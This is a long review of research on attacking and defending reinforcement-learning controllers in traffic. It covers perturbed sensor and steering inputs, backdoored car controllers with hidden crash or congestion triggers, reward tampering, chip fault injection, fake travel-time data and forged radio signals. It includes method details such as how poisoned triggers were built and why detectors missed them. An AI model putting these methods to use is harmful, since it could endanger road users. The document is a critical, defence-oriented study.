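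The attacker is itself a SAC policy, with its own camera on the victim's roof. It maximises

R = C + I × r + (1 − I) × p

C is positive for a side collision, negative for any other collision and zero if there is no collision. I is 1 when the cars are roughly side by side and 0 otherwise. While they are side by side, r rewards the attacker for pointing the victim at the other car. The rest of the time, p penalises any change to the steering, so the attacker learns to wait.

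A second version uses only a motion sensor, which is easier to hide inside the car. The sensor's readings don't show where the other cars are, so this version couldn't learn the attack from the reward alone. It learned to imitate the camera version instead, and was slightly less effective.

The attacker can work without the victim's weights or sensor readings, but it needs an identical copy of the driving agent to train against and physical access to the vehicle to fit the sensor, perhaps during a service. The camera version also uses the simulator's labels for every object in the image, which a hidden camera would not provide.

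### Which driver held up better

At the full budget, the camera attack cut the end-to-end driver's reward by about 84 per cent, and nearly all the side collisions happened at the first car the driver tried to pass. The effect changed sharply between budgets of 0.25 and 0.75. Wu, Zhou and colleagues compared the drivers by attack effort, the average size of the changes over an attack.

| Measure | End-to-end DRL driver | Modular driver |
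|---|---|---|
| Effort above which most attacks succeeded | about 0.5 | about 0.6 |
| Average time to a successful collision | 0.87 s | 1.14 s |
| Shortest time | 0.3 s | 0.9 s |

Both averages are shorter than the 1.25 seconds that the study gives as the best human reaction time in complex conditions, so a person could hardly take over in time.

The modular driver also stayed closer to its path when the effort was low. Wu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the PID controller, which corrects any deviation immediately, while the DRL driver learned to balance accuracy against speed and other goals.

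The difference between the two thresholds is small, and the study ran only ten simulations per budget for each driver. The study also counted an attack as a failure if the car hit the roadside barrier or ran into the back of another car, so an effort below the threshold was not necessarily safe.

The 2025 follow-up changes the overall result. The modular driver still coped best with small changes, but it became highly vulnerable to large ones, which the end-to-end driver handled better. A third driver, also trained with DRL, received eight numbers about its path, speed and previous commands instead of images. It was stable under small changes but deteriorated sharply once they passed a threshold. The main measure was deviation from the planned path, which does not translate directly into a number of crashes.

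Conventional control can also limit attacks on the input. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) streamed misleading patches into the camera images of several CARLA drivers. In some of these drivers, PID control or GPS-based rules overruled false steering or stopping commands from the learned model. Such a rule can block a bad command only if the attack occurs before the rule is applied. Wu, Zhou and colleagues' attacker acts after the PID controller, which can correct the steering only once the car has started to deviate.

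*Optimal Actuator Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and Shi, 2025) rewarded an attacker for pushing a simulated car off course and for avoiding detection. A detector that compared the car's predicted and estimated motion caught only 7 to 15 per cent of the attacks. A conventional controller, not a DRL one, drove the car.

### Why protection against one attack may not help against another

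The attacks change different parts of the control loop. In the table, s is the true state, π the policy and δ the attacker's change.

| Attack | What the policy receives | What happens in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | s + δ | The car carries out π(s + δ) |
| Action | s | The car carries out π(s) + δ |
| Environment's state | A starting state that the attacker has really altered | The car carries out π(s) from there |
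| Hostile road user | s | The next state depends on π(s) and on the attacker's own action |

Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, define robustness to action changes as a contest. The policy should earn the highest possible return against the most harmful choice of δ within the budget:

max over π of [min over attackers of the expected return], with every component of δ at most ε

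Defending against altered commands is a different problem from defending against false readings, and the solutions can conflict. A policy that gives the same output for similar observations is hard to fool with false readings. In the extreme case, a policy that ignored its observations would be immune to false readings, but it would never correct for an altered command.

A simple lane-keeping rule shows the same conflict. Suppose the steering command is −k times the measured distance from the centre of the lane. An attacker who shifts that measurement by 0.2 metres changes the command by 0.2k. If the attacker instead adds a constant b to the command, the car settles where the correction cancels it, b/k metres from the centre. Doubling k halves the drift caused by the altered command but doubles the immediate response to the false measurement.

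*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (Wang and Liu, 2025) studies the attack in the third row. The attacker makes a few changes to the surroundings before the task starts and none afterwards. Each change must be one that could occur in the normal environment, and the limit is on the number of changes rather than their numerical size. On a road, this could mean parking a van or moving some cones. Pan and colleagues instead changed the friction, which altered how the car responds to its commands.

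Wang and Liu tested the idea in the cooking game Overcooked, where the attacker could leave an onion or a dish on an empty counter or put onions in an empty pot. They used the policy's gradients to estimate which items would disturb it most, and the attack significantly reduced the agents' rewards. They also found that existing methods for training robust policies, which were designed for other attacks, may not suit this one. The experiment supports the general point, but a result from a cooking game is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on a road.

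The recent tests with DRL victims all involve a single driver on a motorway. They don't measure the effects on a platoon, where each car follows the one ahead at a short distance, so a hostile car or an altered command could affect every car behind.

An attacker can also change actions during training. *Provably Efficient Action-Manipulation Attack Against Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an attack that replaces the learner's chosen actions with others to control which policy it learns. If the learner doesn't notice the switch, it attributes the result of the substituted action to the one it chose.

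## Backdoors and tampered rewards in training

An attacker who tampers with training does not need to alter the controller's readings or commands afterwards, because the fault is already in the network. A backdoor also stays hidden in ordinary testing, unlike the tampering that made the Duckietown car drive the wrong way.

To plant one, the attacker picks a trigger that they can bring about later and an action that they want in response. They record ordinary observations and the actions that a healthy controller takes, then mix in a few poisoned samples that pair the trigger with the harmful action. Finally they retrain the network on the mixture. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, state what the retrained network has to achieve:

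- on triggers: P(distance between its action and the attacker's action > a small tolerance) ≈ 0
- on everything else: P(distance between its action and the healthy action > a small tolerance) ≈ 0

Ordinary tests check only the behaviour on "everything else", so a backdoored controller can pass them all.

Earlier backdoors in game-playing agents used a patch in the image as the trigger. A car that receives only speeds and distances has no image, so the trigger has to be a traffic situation.

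### A jam-dissolving car with a hidden trigger

When human drivers circle a ring road and all try to hold the same speed, stop-and-go waves soon form without any obstacle. A single automated car can smooth them out, as field trials with real cars have shown. Wang and colleagues trained such a car with DDPG in the simulator SUMO, on a one-lane ring 230 metres long with 21 vehicles. The car observes only itself and the vehicle ahead, and it sets its own acceleration. Its reward is

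r = max(0, 1 − D/v) + max(0, 1 − C/c)

D is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the vehicles' speeds and the desired speed v. C is the typical change in their speeds since the last step, and c is the largest possible change. The reward is therefore highest when all the vehicles drive steadily at the desired speed. The healthy controller was switched on after 100 seconds and removed the waves in about 50 seconds. The vehicles then drove at about 3.8 metres per second, roughly 5 metres apart.

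A trigger consists of three numbers: the automated car's speed, the speed of the vehicle ahead and the gap between them. These can't take arbitrary values, because traffic physics rules out many combinations. Wang and colleagues used simulation data to estimate how top speeds, minimum gaps, reaction times and braking rates vary between drivers, and drew triggers only from plausible combinations. They also measured how unusual each trigger was with the Mahalanobis distance:

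d(x) = √[(x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)]

Here m is the average genuine reading and S describes how the readings vary together, so a short gap at high speed scores as more unusual than the same gap at low speed. A trigger passed if it was no further from the average than the distance that covers 99 per cent of genuine readings. This test is lenient, because a trigger can pass and still be much rarer than typical traffic.

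The data contained 80,000 genuine samples and 800 trigger samples, so about 1 per cent of it was poisoned. The table describes two attacks on the one-lane ring.

| | Congestion attack | Crash attack |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the automated car | about 3.94 m/s | about 4.02 m/s |
| Speed of the vehicle ahead | about 3.35 m/s | about 1.99 m/s |
| Gap | about 12.3 m | about 2.4 m |
| Healthy response in the run shown | Accelerate at 0.18 m/s² | Brake at 2.98 m/s² |
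| Backdoored response in the run shown | Brake at 2.1 m/s², then accelerate at 0.59 m/s² | Accelerate at 0.78 m/s² |

The attacker drives the vehicle ahead and activates the backdoor by adjusting its speed. In the congestion attack, the automated car brakes unnecessarily. The human drivers behind react late and brake harder, and the traffic waves return. In the example run, the trigger appeared at 155 seconds, waves formed at around 180 seconds, and some vehicles stopped completely. The waves travel backwards, away from the attacker, which makes the cause hard to trace. Wang and colleagues give no success rate for this attack and show it on only one lane.

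The paper calls the crash attack an "insurance attack" because in many countries the driver behind is at fault in a rear-end collision. The attack succeeded in all 20 simulations, each with a different random start.

In the run described in detail, the attacker slowed to about 2.2 metres per second with the automated car 2.17 metres behind and closing at 1.76 metres per second. The cars collided one second later. If the automated car had held its speed, they would have collided after about 1.2 seconds, so the crash was due almost entirely to its failure to brake, rather than to its acceleration. The impact speed was about 2.5 metres per second (9 km/h), so the attack is better suited to insurance fraud than to injuring someone.

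Without the trigger, the backdoored controller earned an average total reward of 468.2, 0.2 per cent less than the healthy controller's 469.2. This average covers three runs of 400 seconds each, which is short for testing whether the backdoor ever activates by accident. A trigger that looks like ordinary traffic is easier to hide, but it is also more likely that a driver will set it off unintentionally. Wang and colleagues did not measure how often that would happen.

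Wang and colleagues report one crash on a two-lane ring with 21 vehicles per lane, where the automated car also changes lanes to smooth the traffic. The attackers had trained the car to accelerate at about 0.69 m/s² when triggered. It accelerated at only 0.09 m/s² but still crashed, again because it didn't brake. The wreck blocked one lane and caused stop-and-go waves in the other.

Two existing methods for detecting backdoors failed. Both examine the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. The spectral signatures method flags samples that lie unusually far along the direction in which the activations vary most. Activation clustering splits the activations into two groups, with the aim of isolating the triggers in one of them. A score for how cleanly the groups separate was 0.75 for the poisoned data and 0.74 for the genuine data, too close to reveal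 the poisoning. Penalising large network weights during training, a standard precaution against overfitting, did not prevent the crash either.

### Blurring the trigger with noise

Four of the five researchers behind the attack later proposed a defence that does not need to find the trigger inside the network. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Smoothing Distribution Exploration for Backdoor Neutralization in Deep Learning-based Traffic Systems*, adapted randomised smoothing, which replaces the controller M with

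F(x) = average of M(x + e), where e is random Gaussian noise

The controller adds noise to each reading to make many slightly different versions, computes an action for each version, and the car carries out the average. If the trigger occupies a small region of the possible readings, the noise moves most versions out of it. Suppose the backdoored network accelerates at 0.4 m/s² inside that region and brakes at 3 m/s² just outside. If a fifth of the noisy versions stay inside, the average is 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.8 × 3 ≈ −2.3 m/s², and the car brakes.

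Too little noise leaves the backdoor working, while too much makes the car drive badly. The researchers gave each of the three readings its own noise level and scored each combination by

score = (average speed / spread of speeds) ÷ trigger sensitivity

The bracket measures how fast and steadily the whole ring moves. Trigger sensitivity is calculated by feeding the network a mixture of genuine and trigger samples and testing whether its internal activations form one cluster or two. Two clusters mean the network still processes triggers differently from genuine samples. The sensitivity is the relative difference between this test's result and the result for genuine samples alone.

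Calculating each score requires a simulation, so they trained a second network to predict the score from the noise levels. They then drew random combinations of noise levels and accepted only those whose predicted score passed a threshold. The threshold rose with each acceptance until no further combination passed.

The best noise levels were 0.1 for each speed and 0.4 for the gap, relative to the usual size of each quantity. Using the same noise level for all three readings gave lower scores. When the search could also shift the readings up or down, it again put most of the noise on the gap (0.49, against less than 0.04 for the speeds). So the backdoor probably depended mainly on the gap.

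After smoothing, the car's accelerations in response to trigger samples fell sharply, while those for genuine samples stayed similar in size. The car still removed the stop-and-go waves on the same 21-vehicle, 230-metre ring. Wang and colleagues conclude that the defence neutralised every trigger sample without harming normal operation.

The evidence for "without harming" mostly concerns traffic flow. If the gap is scaled by the normal 5 metres, a noise level of 0.4 means a typical error of 2 metres, more than the 1.9-metre gap at the centre of the trigger. When a car ahead really brakes hard, many noisy versions of the reading will overstate the gap and call for gentler braking. The study reports neither a crash rate nor a test of emergency braking, and it tests only the crash attack.

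The defender needs example triggers in order to choose the noise. Wang and colleagues generated their examples with the same method that *Stop-and-Go* used for the attack. A real defender would have to guess the attacker's method, and an attacker who expected smoothing could plant a trigger that covers a wider range of gaps.

### Triggers made of driving manoeuvres

A trigger can also be a sequence of events. Yu and Liu (2022), in *Don't Watch Me*, trained a car to crash after another car performs a particular series of moves over four or five time steps, so no single moment reveals the attack. In one version, the attacker's car starts in the lane to the victim's right, 30 to 60 metres ahead. It moves left into the victim's lane and speeds up to 25 metres per second, holds that speed for one step, then moves back to the right and slows to 20.

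*Stop-and-Go* attached a fixed harmful action to its trigger. Yu and Liu instead change the reward and let the car find out for itself how to crash. In 30 per cent of the training episodes, the simulator looks for a car in a suitable position and makes it perform the manoeuvre. For a limited time afterwards, the victim's reward becomes

r = 2.5 × (1 if it crashes, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × (60 − gap)/60

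The normal reward favours speed and a safe distance, and subtracts 1.2 for a crash. Under the attack, the victim instead gains reward by closing the gap to the car ahead, and gains most by hitting something. Gaps larger than 60 metres count as 60.

The victim is a type of DQN with a memory component, which carries information from one step to the next, and an attention component, which gives more weight to the cars that matter most to the victim's route. Yu and Liu also planted the same backdoors in versions with only one of these components. The table shows how often the victim crashed within the set time after the trigger.

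| Road and trigger | Memory and attention | Memory only | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, moves left then right | 100% | 39% | 4% |
| Motorway, moves right then left | 100% | 33% | 5% |
| Overtaking on a two-way road | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 98.5% | 79% | 31% |

The version without memory hardly learned the backdoor. Even its 31 per cent at the roundabout may be due to ordinary bad driving, since it crashed in 36 per cent of roundabout episodes without any trigger. The full version drove best overall before the attack and was the most vulnerable to it, because its memory helps it predict traffic and also lets it recognise the trigger manoeuvre.

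With no trigger present, the backdoor reduced the full version's reward by at most 3.1 per cent. The full version crashed in 2 to 4 per cent of episodes on the motorway and the two-way road, about as often as the clean version. At the roundabout, it crashed in 24 per cent of episodes, against 20 per cent for the clean version. Both roundabout crash rates are too high for use on a road, so the motorway results are better evidence of how well a backdoor could go undetected in a usable controller.

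Yu and Liu tried the same two detection methods as Wang and colleagues on 24,000 samples, 494 of them poisoned, and both failed. Both methods examine each sample separately, so Yu and Liu argue that a detector has to examine sequences. Comparing the training log with the crash records may be an easier way to catch this particular attack. Yu and Liu tried to keep the false rewards similar in size to the genuine ones, but a crash that earns +2.5 instead of −1.2 would stand out in that comparison.

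This attack would work only if the attacker controlled the training. Yu and Liu imagine a developer who lacks the computing power or driving simulations to train the car and pays another company to do it. If that company is the attacker, it also controls the training log, so the developer would need to repeat part of the training to check the log.

*Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) applies the idea to junctions. The trigger is again a special way of driving. The controller normally tries to reduce the waiting time of all vehicles around the junction, but the trigger makes it count only some of that waiting time.

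### Tampering with the reward alone

An attacker who tampers only with the reward, as in the Duckietown experiment, needs no trigger. How much they have to change the reward depends on how much better the right action is. Suppose they want a traffic signal to choose phase b in a state s where phase a is better. It is enough to reduce the reward for a in that state by more than

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

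where both values assume that the signal will choose b whenever it returns to s and will otherwise act as well as it can. If a is worth −40 and b is worth −43, a penalty slightly above 3 will do. States in which two phases are almost equally good are therefore the cheapest to corrupt, though also the least harmful. Once the signal has learned to avoid a, it rarely incurs the penalty, so an inspection late in training might find hardly any false rewards.

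Who could tamper with the reward depends on where the controller learns. If it trains in a simulator, as the Kuwaiti controller did, the reward is a line of code on the developer's computer. An employee, a contractor or someone who has broken into that computer could change it. But anyone with that much access could also plant a backdoor, which is harder to notice, so it isn't obvious why they would tamper with the reward instead.

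Reward tampering makes more sense against a traffic signal that keeps learning after it is installed. Such a signal has to calculate its reward from detectors or V2I reports, so a driver can change the reward by sending false reports, without breaking into any system. But always adding the same number of invented cars would achieve little. If the reward is minus the queue length, ten invented cars lower every reward by 10 and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The Cologne controller's reward is the improvement since the last decision, so a constant number of invented cars cancels out.

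During training, a driver's false reports have to depend on what the signal does. For example, a driver could report extra cars only while another road has a green light, so that the signal would learn that giving that road green makes queues grow. Fooling the Cologne controller after training is much easier, because the same driver could use a constant false report.

Other ways of training would give more people a chance to tamper with the process. If an operator trains a controller on recorded traffic, anyone who can edit the records can edit the rewards in them. If several cities or fleets train a controller together, each participant can contribute false data.

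### Faults in the chip that learns

Someone with physical access to a learning controller can also corrupt its calculations directly. In *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning*, Slooff, Etim and colleagues (2026) ran learning programs on a microcontroller and briefly disturbed its power supply while it was calculating. One of their tests used a simulated four-way junction in SUMO.

The controller in that test is not a DRL controller. It stores its Q-values in a table with 256 traffic states and two phases, 512 entries in all, instead of estimating them with a neural network. Every five seconds it picks a phase and updates one entry:

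Q(s, a) ← 0.9 × Q(s, a) + 0.1 × [r + 0.99 × highest Q in the next state]

An ordinary error in a Q-table entry fades because each update keeps only 90 per cent of the old value. But some disturbances set an entry to +∞, and it never recovers because 90 per cent of infinity is still infinity. The "highest Q" term in the update also copies the infinite value to the states that lead to that entry's state.

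A single infinite entry raised the accumulated waiting time from about 133 to 19,500 seconds, and the average queue from 7 to 35 vehicles. The damage lasted for the rest of the 100 training episodes, even though the attacker had stopped interfering. Only about 20 of the 512 entries became infinite, but they were for the congested states that the junction now kept returning to. These figures are averages of three repeats.

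The attack worked only because the controller was still learning. When Slooff and colleagues disturbed the chip while it was choosing a phase from a finished table, they could not reliably force a wrong phase. In the main test, 99 to 100 per cent of their attempts crashed the device instead, which an operator would notice.

Slooff and colleagues also tested a version that keeps three copies of the table and uses the majority value. Of 200 attempts to corrupt an update, 72 caused an error and 128 halted the device. The majority vote corrected all 72 errors. But the three copies share the same reward, so the vote cannot detect a false reward. They also suggest rejecting infinite or undefined values before they enter the table. This would have stopped the attack that did the damage here, but they did not test it.

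Neural networks are also vulnerable. In separate tests on a small DQN that learned a grid game, the most successful disturbances turned all 340 weights into undefined values. Slooff and colleagues did not test a DQN at the junction. In all their tests, the chip also made the attack considerably easier by sending out a signal just before each targeted calculation. A real attacker would need to work out the timing from something else, such as the controller's communications, and practise on an identical device first.

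## Routing, fleet dispatch and vehicle communications

Route planners and dispatchers depend on orders, positions and travel times that outsiders supply, so they are easier to reach than a chip, which an attacker needs physical access to disturb. Wang and colleagues attacked a delivery van's energy management system, which controls when the van burns fuel but not its route.

In studies of routing itself, reinforcement learning is sometimes the victim and sometimes the attacker or the detector.

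### False traffic jams

Navigation apps estimate travel times partly from location data sent by their users' phones. Simon Weckert made Google Maps mark a street as congested by pulling a cart with 99 smartphones along it. The app then suggested other routes to drivers.

Eghtesad, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Assessing False-Data Injection Attacks on Transportation Networks*, trained a DRL attacker to add false delays to the travel times that drivers see across a whole city. A budget limits the total delay added at each step. A city has too many roads for one agent to handle (Chicago's network has 2,950 links), so they divided the map into districts. One agent divides the budget among the districts, and a local agent in each district allocates its share to particular roads.

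Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, removed the budget and added an opponent. A detector now watches the reported travel times, and the attacker has to hold back to avoid being caught. The real travel time on a road is

travel time = time when empty × [1 + b(n/c)ᵖ]

Here n is the number of vehicles on the road, c is its capacity, and b and p set how sharply travel time rises with traffic. With the common values b = 0.15 and p = 4, driving a road at twice its capacity takes 3.4 times as long as driving it empty. Making one road look delayed can therefore slow traffic on another by sending too many drivers there.

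Drivers choose at random but favour the route that looks faster. The probability of each route is proportional to

e^(−θ × expected travel time)

A larger θ means that drivers follow the app more strictly. If θ is 0.5 per minute and two routes take 10 and 12 minutes, about 73 per cent of drivers take the faster one. If the attacker adds a false delay of 4 minutes to that route, only 27 per cent take it.

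The attacker and the detector are both PPO policies. At each step, the attacker observes the whole network and every trip, and chooses a delay to add to each road. Its reward is the number of vehicles still on their way. The detector observes only the reported travel times, including those from recent steps, and decides whether to raise an alarm. A correct alarm ends the attack permanently, and the detector receives a fixed penalty for a false alarm.

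Training the detector against one attacker would teach it only that attacker's habits. Eghtesad and colleagues therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side can improve by changing its own. If A* and D* are the equilibrium attacker and detector, and T is the total travel time, then leaving aside the cost of false alarms

T(A, D*) ≤ T(A*, D*) ≤ T(A*, D)

for every other attacker A and detector D. The left half is the useful one for a road operator, because it means that no other attacker can cause more delay against D* than A* does.

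The search starts with an attacker that does nothing and a detector that never raises an alarm. In each round, PPO trains a new attacker against the detectors found so far, then a new detector against the attackers. The program then calculates how often each side should use each of its policies. The method would reach an equilibrium if every new policy were the best possible reply, but PPO only approximates the best reply. A better attacker than A* may therefore exist, and the bound on the delay is an estimate.

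The result was tested on two artificial networks and on Sioux Falls, a standard test network with 24 junctions and 76 road links. The comparison attacks spread delays in proportion to traffic or added random delays to one district. The comparison detector raised an alarm when recent travel times looked unlikely under normal conditions.

| | 6 junctions | 20 junctions | Sioux Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
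| Advantage of the learned attacker over the best alternative | 19% | 11% | 22% |
| Advantage of the learned detector over the best alternative | 4% | 34% | 14% |

The paper is less clear about how much delay remains with the detector in place. In the results section, the detector limits deviations in travel time "by" 35, 24 and 38 per cent for the three networks. In the conclusion, it limits them "to" 34 per cent. If "to" is right, an attack in Sioux Falls would still lengthen travel by more than a third. The conclusion also attributes a 22 per cent advantage to the detector, but in the results that is the attacker's figure for Sioux Falls.

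Normal traffic was also easy for the detector to recognise because the number of vehicles on each trip varied by only 0.05 per cent between simulations, far less than on a real road. Eghtesad and colleagues argue that the penalty for false alarms would train a detector to ignore accidents and large public events, but the experiments include neither.

Only the attacker and detector learn in this study. The drivers follow the formula above, and no learned controller runs a fleet. The detector is a DRL policy that the attacker learns to evade, but it only raises alarms and doesn't route vehicles. A DRL dispatcher that took its travel times from the same app would also receive the false delays, but the experiments don't show how it would respond.

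### How a new customer changes the best route

Learned route planners, usually called neural solvers, are a more direct test. The solver takes a map of customers and builds a route one stop at a time. Each action chooses the next stop, and the reward is the negative of the finished route's length. In the travelling salesman problem, a single vehicle visits every stop and returns to the start. In capacitated vehicle routing, each customer has a demand and each van has limited capacity, so the solver must also divide the customers among several trips.

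The effect of an attack that changes a routing solver's customers is hard to measure, because the attack also changes the shortest possible tour. Suppose a depot A and three customers B, C and D lie at the corners of a rectangle 8 km long and 6 km wide. The shortest tour follows the edges and is 28 km long. Then a new customer, Z, orders from a point 3 km outside the rectangle, opposite the middle of the long side AB. Z is 5 km from both A and B, so visiting it adds 5 + 5 − 8 = 2 km and the shortest tour becomes 30 km.

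A solver that returns a tour of 30 km has made no mistake, although its tour is longer than before. If it visits Z between B and C instead, the tour is 36.8 km long. That is 32 per cent longer than the old tour but only 23 per cent longer than the new optimum, and the solver is to blame only for the 23 per cent. This figure is the optimality gap:

gap = (length of the solver's route − length of the best route) / length of the best route

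Moving a customer can change the best order of visits without changing the length of the best tour. If Z moves to the opposite side of the rectangle, the best tour is still 30 km, but the van should now visit Z between C and D. Keeping the old order would make the tour 39.7 km.

Working out the new optimum after every change would be slow for large problems. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, avoid this by adding customers only where they can prove the answer. If P and Q are neighbours on the best route, the van should visit Z between them whenever

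d(P, Z) + d(Z, Q) − d(P, Q)

is smaller than the same detour for every other pair of stops. In the example, the detour is 2 km between A and B and at least 4.8 km for any other pair. The attacker can therefore use the solver's gradients to search for a position that misleads it, and always knows the correct route.

*A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs* (2022) takes a different approach to the problem.

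The attack changes a task only in ways that cannot lengthen the best route, such as shortening a road. Any increase in the length of the solver's route therefore comes from a weakness in the solver. The attacker is a reinforcement learner that needs no access to the solver's workings. The attack also worked on conventional software, reducing the performance of the commercial solver Gurobi by 20 per cent in one case.

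*TRCM* (2026) tested solvers on one map with 500 different sets of customer demands and recorded how much the total cost changed. The average change was 0.197 for its own solver and 0.246 for POMO, an established solver. Some change would be correct, since different demands call for different routes. The measure leaves out the best possible cost for each set of demands, so it can't separate a solver's mistakes from harder tasks. *TRCM* distinguishes this test from adversarial routing.

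### Attacks on learned route planners

Geisler and colleagues attacked a network that predicts which roads belong to the best tour of 20 stops. Adding five stops was enough to make its tours over 2 per cent longer than the best ones. A simple rule of thumb produces tours 2.3 per cent longer than the best on ordinary tasks, so the attack left little reason to use a neural network. The network learned from routes supplied by a conventional solver, not by trial and error, so the result does not count as an attack on DRL.

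Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, did attack a solver trained with reinforcement learning, POMO. The attack changes the task step by step to increase

(length of the route / average length of sampled routes) × log(probability of the route)

The attack requires the solver's gradients and, in the travelling salesman problem, moves the customers on the map. The ratio gives long routes more weight, so the changes tend to make the solver more confident in bad routes. The table gives the average gap over 1,000 tasks.

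| Task | No attack | Under attack | Three retrained solvers under a new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tour, 100 stops | 0.14% | 35.8% | 0.22% |
| One tour, 200 stops | 0.74% | 63.5% | 0.95% |
| Limited van capacity, 100 customers | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.77% |
| Limited van capacity, 200 customers | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.2% |

Retraining a single solver on attacked tasks cut its gap on those tasks from 35.8 to 0.33 per cent, but raised its gap on ordinary tasks from 0.14 to 0.37 per cent. Geisler and colleagues had argued that a large enough network need not get worse on ordinary tasks, because every altered task still has a correct answer. To avoid this loss, Zhou and colleagues trained three solvers together, used another network to assign training tasks among them, and kept the best of the three routes. On ordinary tours of 100 stops, the combined solvers did slightly better than the original.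 However, the test attacked each solver separately, and an attack on all three at once might do more harm.

Conventional solvers performed much better on the same tasks. LKH3 stayed within 0.005 per cent of the best tour. Another solver took less than a second per task on average for the attacked deliveries to 100 customers. A delivery company that plans its routes overnight could run such a solver as a check and use whichever route is shorter. *Learning Constraints-Based Adaptive Hypergraph Neural Networks for Solving Vehicle Routing Problems* (2025) suggests why conventional solvers are more robust. Google's OR-Tools was less sensitive than neural solvers to random noise in the demands because it can repair a route repeatedly, whereas the neural solvers build it once.

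Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, extended the attack to solvers that balance several goals. These solvers return a set of compromises, which is judged by its hypervolume, roughly the range of outcomes that the set improves on. Under attack, one solver scored 4.32 per cent below a conventional one on a two-goal delivery problem with 100 customers. The attack probably caused only part of this gap, since the same solver was 2.11 per cent behind on a separate set of unattacked tasks. After retraining, it beat the conventional solver on those tasks by 1.96 per cent, so the conventional solver's solutions are a good benchmark but not the true optimum.

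It is debatable whether any of these experiments is an attack in the ordinary sense. Zhou and colleagues note that there may be no deliberate attacker in practice, and they use "attack" for any method that finds tasks the solver handles badly. They don't require the changes to be unnoticeable, and an outsider could hardly change the locations of a hundred customers. Geisler and colleagues added five customers, which is more realistic because anyone can order parcels to five chosen addresses.

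The experiments also treat the altered customers as real. If someone placed false orders and cancelled them after the van had left, the solver might have planned a near-optimal route that included the false customers. The optimality gap would then be close to zero even if the van wasted an hour, so a test of false orders would need to measure what happens on the road.

### Taxi dispatch and other fleets

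DRL is already used commercially in ride-hailing, according to *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). A dispatch system relies on positions and requests from thousands of phones, so false requests could draw empty cars to the wrong district. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), a survey, mentions a training method that makes a dispatch system's value estimates less sensitive to noise and adversarial changes, but this is a precaution rather than a test of an attack.

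A search of the arXiv preprint server found no study of attacks on DRL ride-hailing dispatch, but a single search can't rule one out. The search did not cover fleet rebalancing, warehouse robots, delivery drones, rail or shipping, which leaves open whether anyone has attacked DRL controllers in those areas. The drone attack in *ASGARD* concerns flight commands, not delivery planning.

### Forged radio signals

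Connected vehicles also depend on a controller that shares out radio capacity. Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) attacked a PPO controller of this kind in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks Against DRL-Based Resource Allocation in Intelligent O-RAN for V2X*. O-RAN is a mobile network design with open interfaces, on which operators can run other companies' control software.

The controller divides blocks of radio capacity among three groups of users. One streams video, one consists of sensors and services such as parking, and one needs very fast, reliable links for remote driving or collision avoidance. Its inputs include the traffic load, transmission power, the quality of each radio channel and the length of the data queue. It was trained on data from 89 hours of trials on a large network emulator.

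Ergu and colleagues tested attacks in which a compromised vehicle or a jammer fakes signal power so that the controller misjudges the radio conditions. They compared FGSM, PGD and their own method, the policy infiltration attack, which, like PGD, changes the inputs repeatedly along the gradient. Their method did the most damage, with changes of at most 0.01 to the scaled inputs. The data rate for the safety-related group fell by 40 per cent. With 40 users making requests at once, the rate per user fell from 3.4 to 2.4 megabits per second.

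In the tests by Ergu and colleagues, the attack cut packet delivery from 82.58 to 22.26 per cent, a drop of 60 percentage points, or 73 per cent of the original rate. The paper reports this as a "77.74% reduction", but that figure is the total failure rate under attack, which includes failures that would have happened anyway. The paper defines packet delivery as the share of attempts to allocate radio capacity that succeed, which is not quite the same as the share of messages that arrive.

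The paper calls the attack white-box in some places and black-box in others, but the attack uses the controller's gradients. As written, the FGSM and PGD versions also alter the channel reading of every user in the network. An attacker with one stolen car could fake that car's signal but would have much less control over other users' readings. At the Cologne junction, access to more inputs mattered far more than access to the weights, and the same may be true here.

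Ergu and colleagues warn of collisions and disrupted platoons, but they measured only network performance, not whether cars would brake late or crash. The added delay of up to 2.5 milliseconds would probably matter little by itself, since a car at 30 metres per second travels 7.5 centimetres in that time.

Lost messages could matter more. Suppose a car broadcasts its position ten times a second and each message arrives independently with the reported probability. A full second without a message would almost never occur in normal operation, but under attack it would occur about 8 per cent of the time. Whether that causes a crash depends on what the receiving car does when the messages stop, and a car that also has its own radar or cameras might barely react. Testing this would require connecting the attacked radio controller to a driving simulator and counting the collisions.

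## Defences and how they were tested

A defence is useful only if it works against an attacker who knows about it and the controller still performs well when nobody attacks. The defences covered so far leave doubts on both points. Haydari and colleagues' detector at traffic signals was never tested against an attack designed to evade it. The noise that neutralised the backdoor in the car that dissolves traffic jams might weaken an emergency stop, and the retrained home battery controller saved less electricity.

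### Training as a game between a controller and an attacker

In adversarial training, the controller practises against an attacker. The usual version is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the controller loses. For false readings, the objective is

max over π of [min over attackers of the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], with every δₜ within ε

Here the controller sees sₜ + δₜ, while the reward depends on the true state sₜ.

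An early version for cars comes from Ferdowsi, Challita and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Security and Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Systems*. One car follows another and has four sources for the leader's speed: its camera, its radar, a roadside sensor and a radio message from the leader. It combines them into a weighted average:

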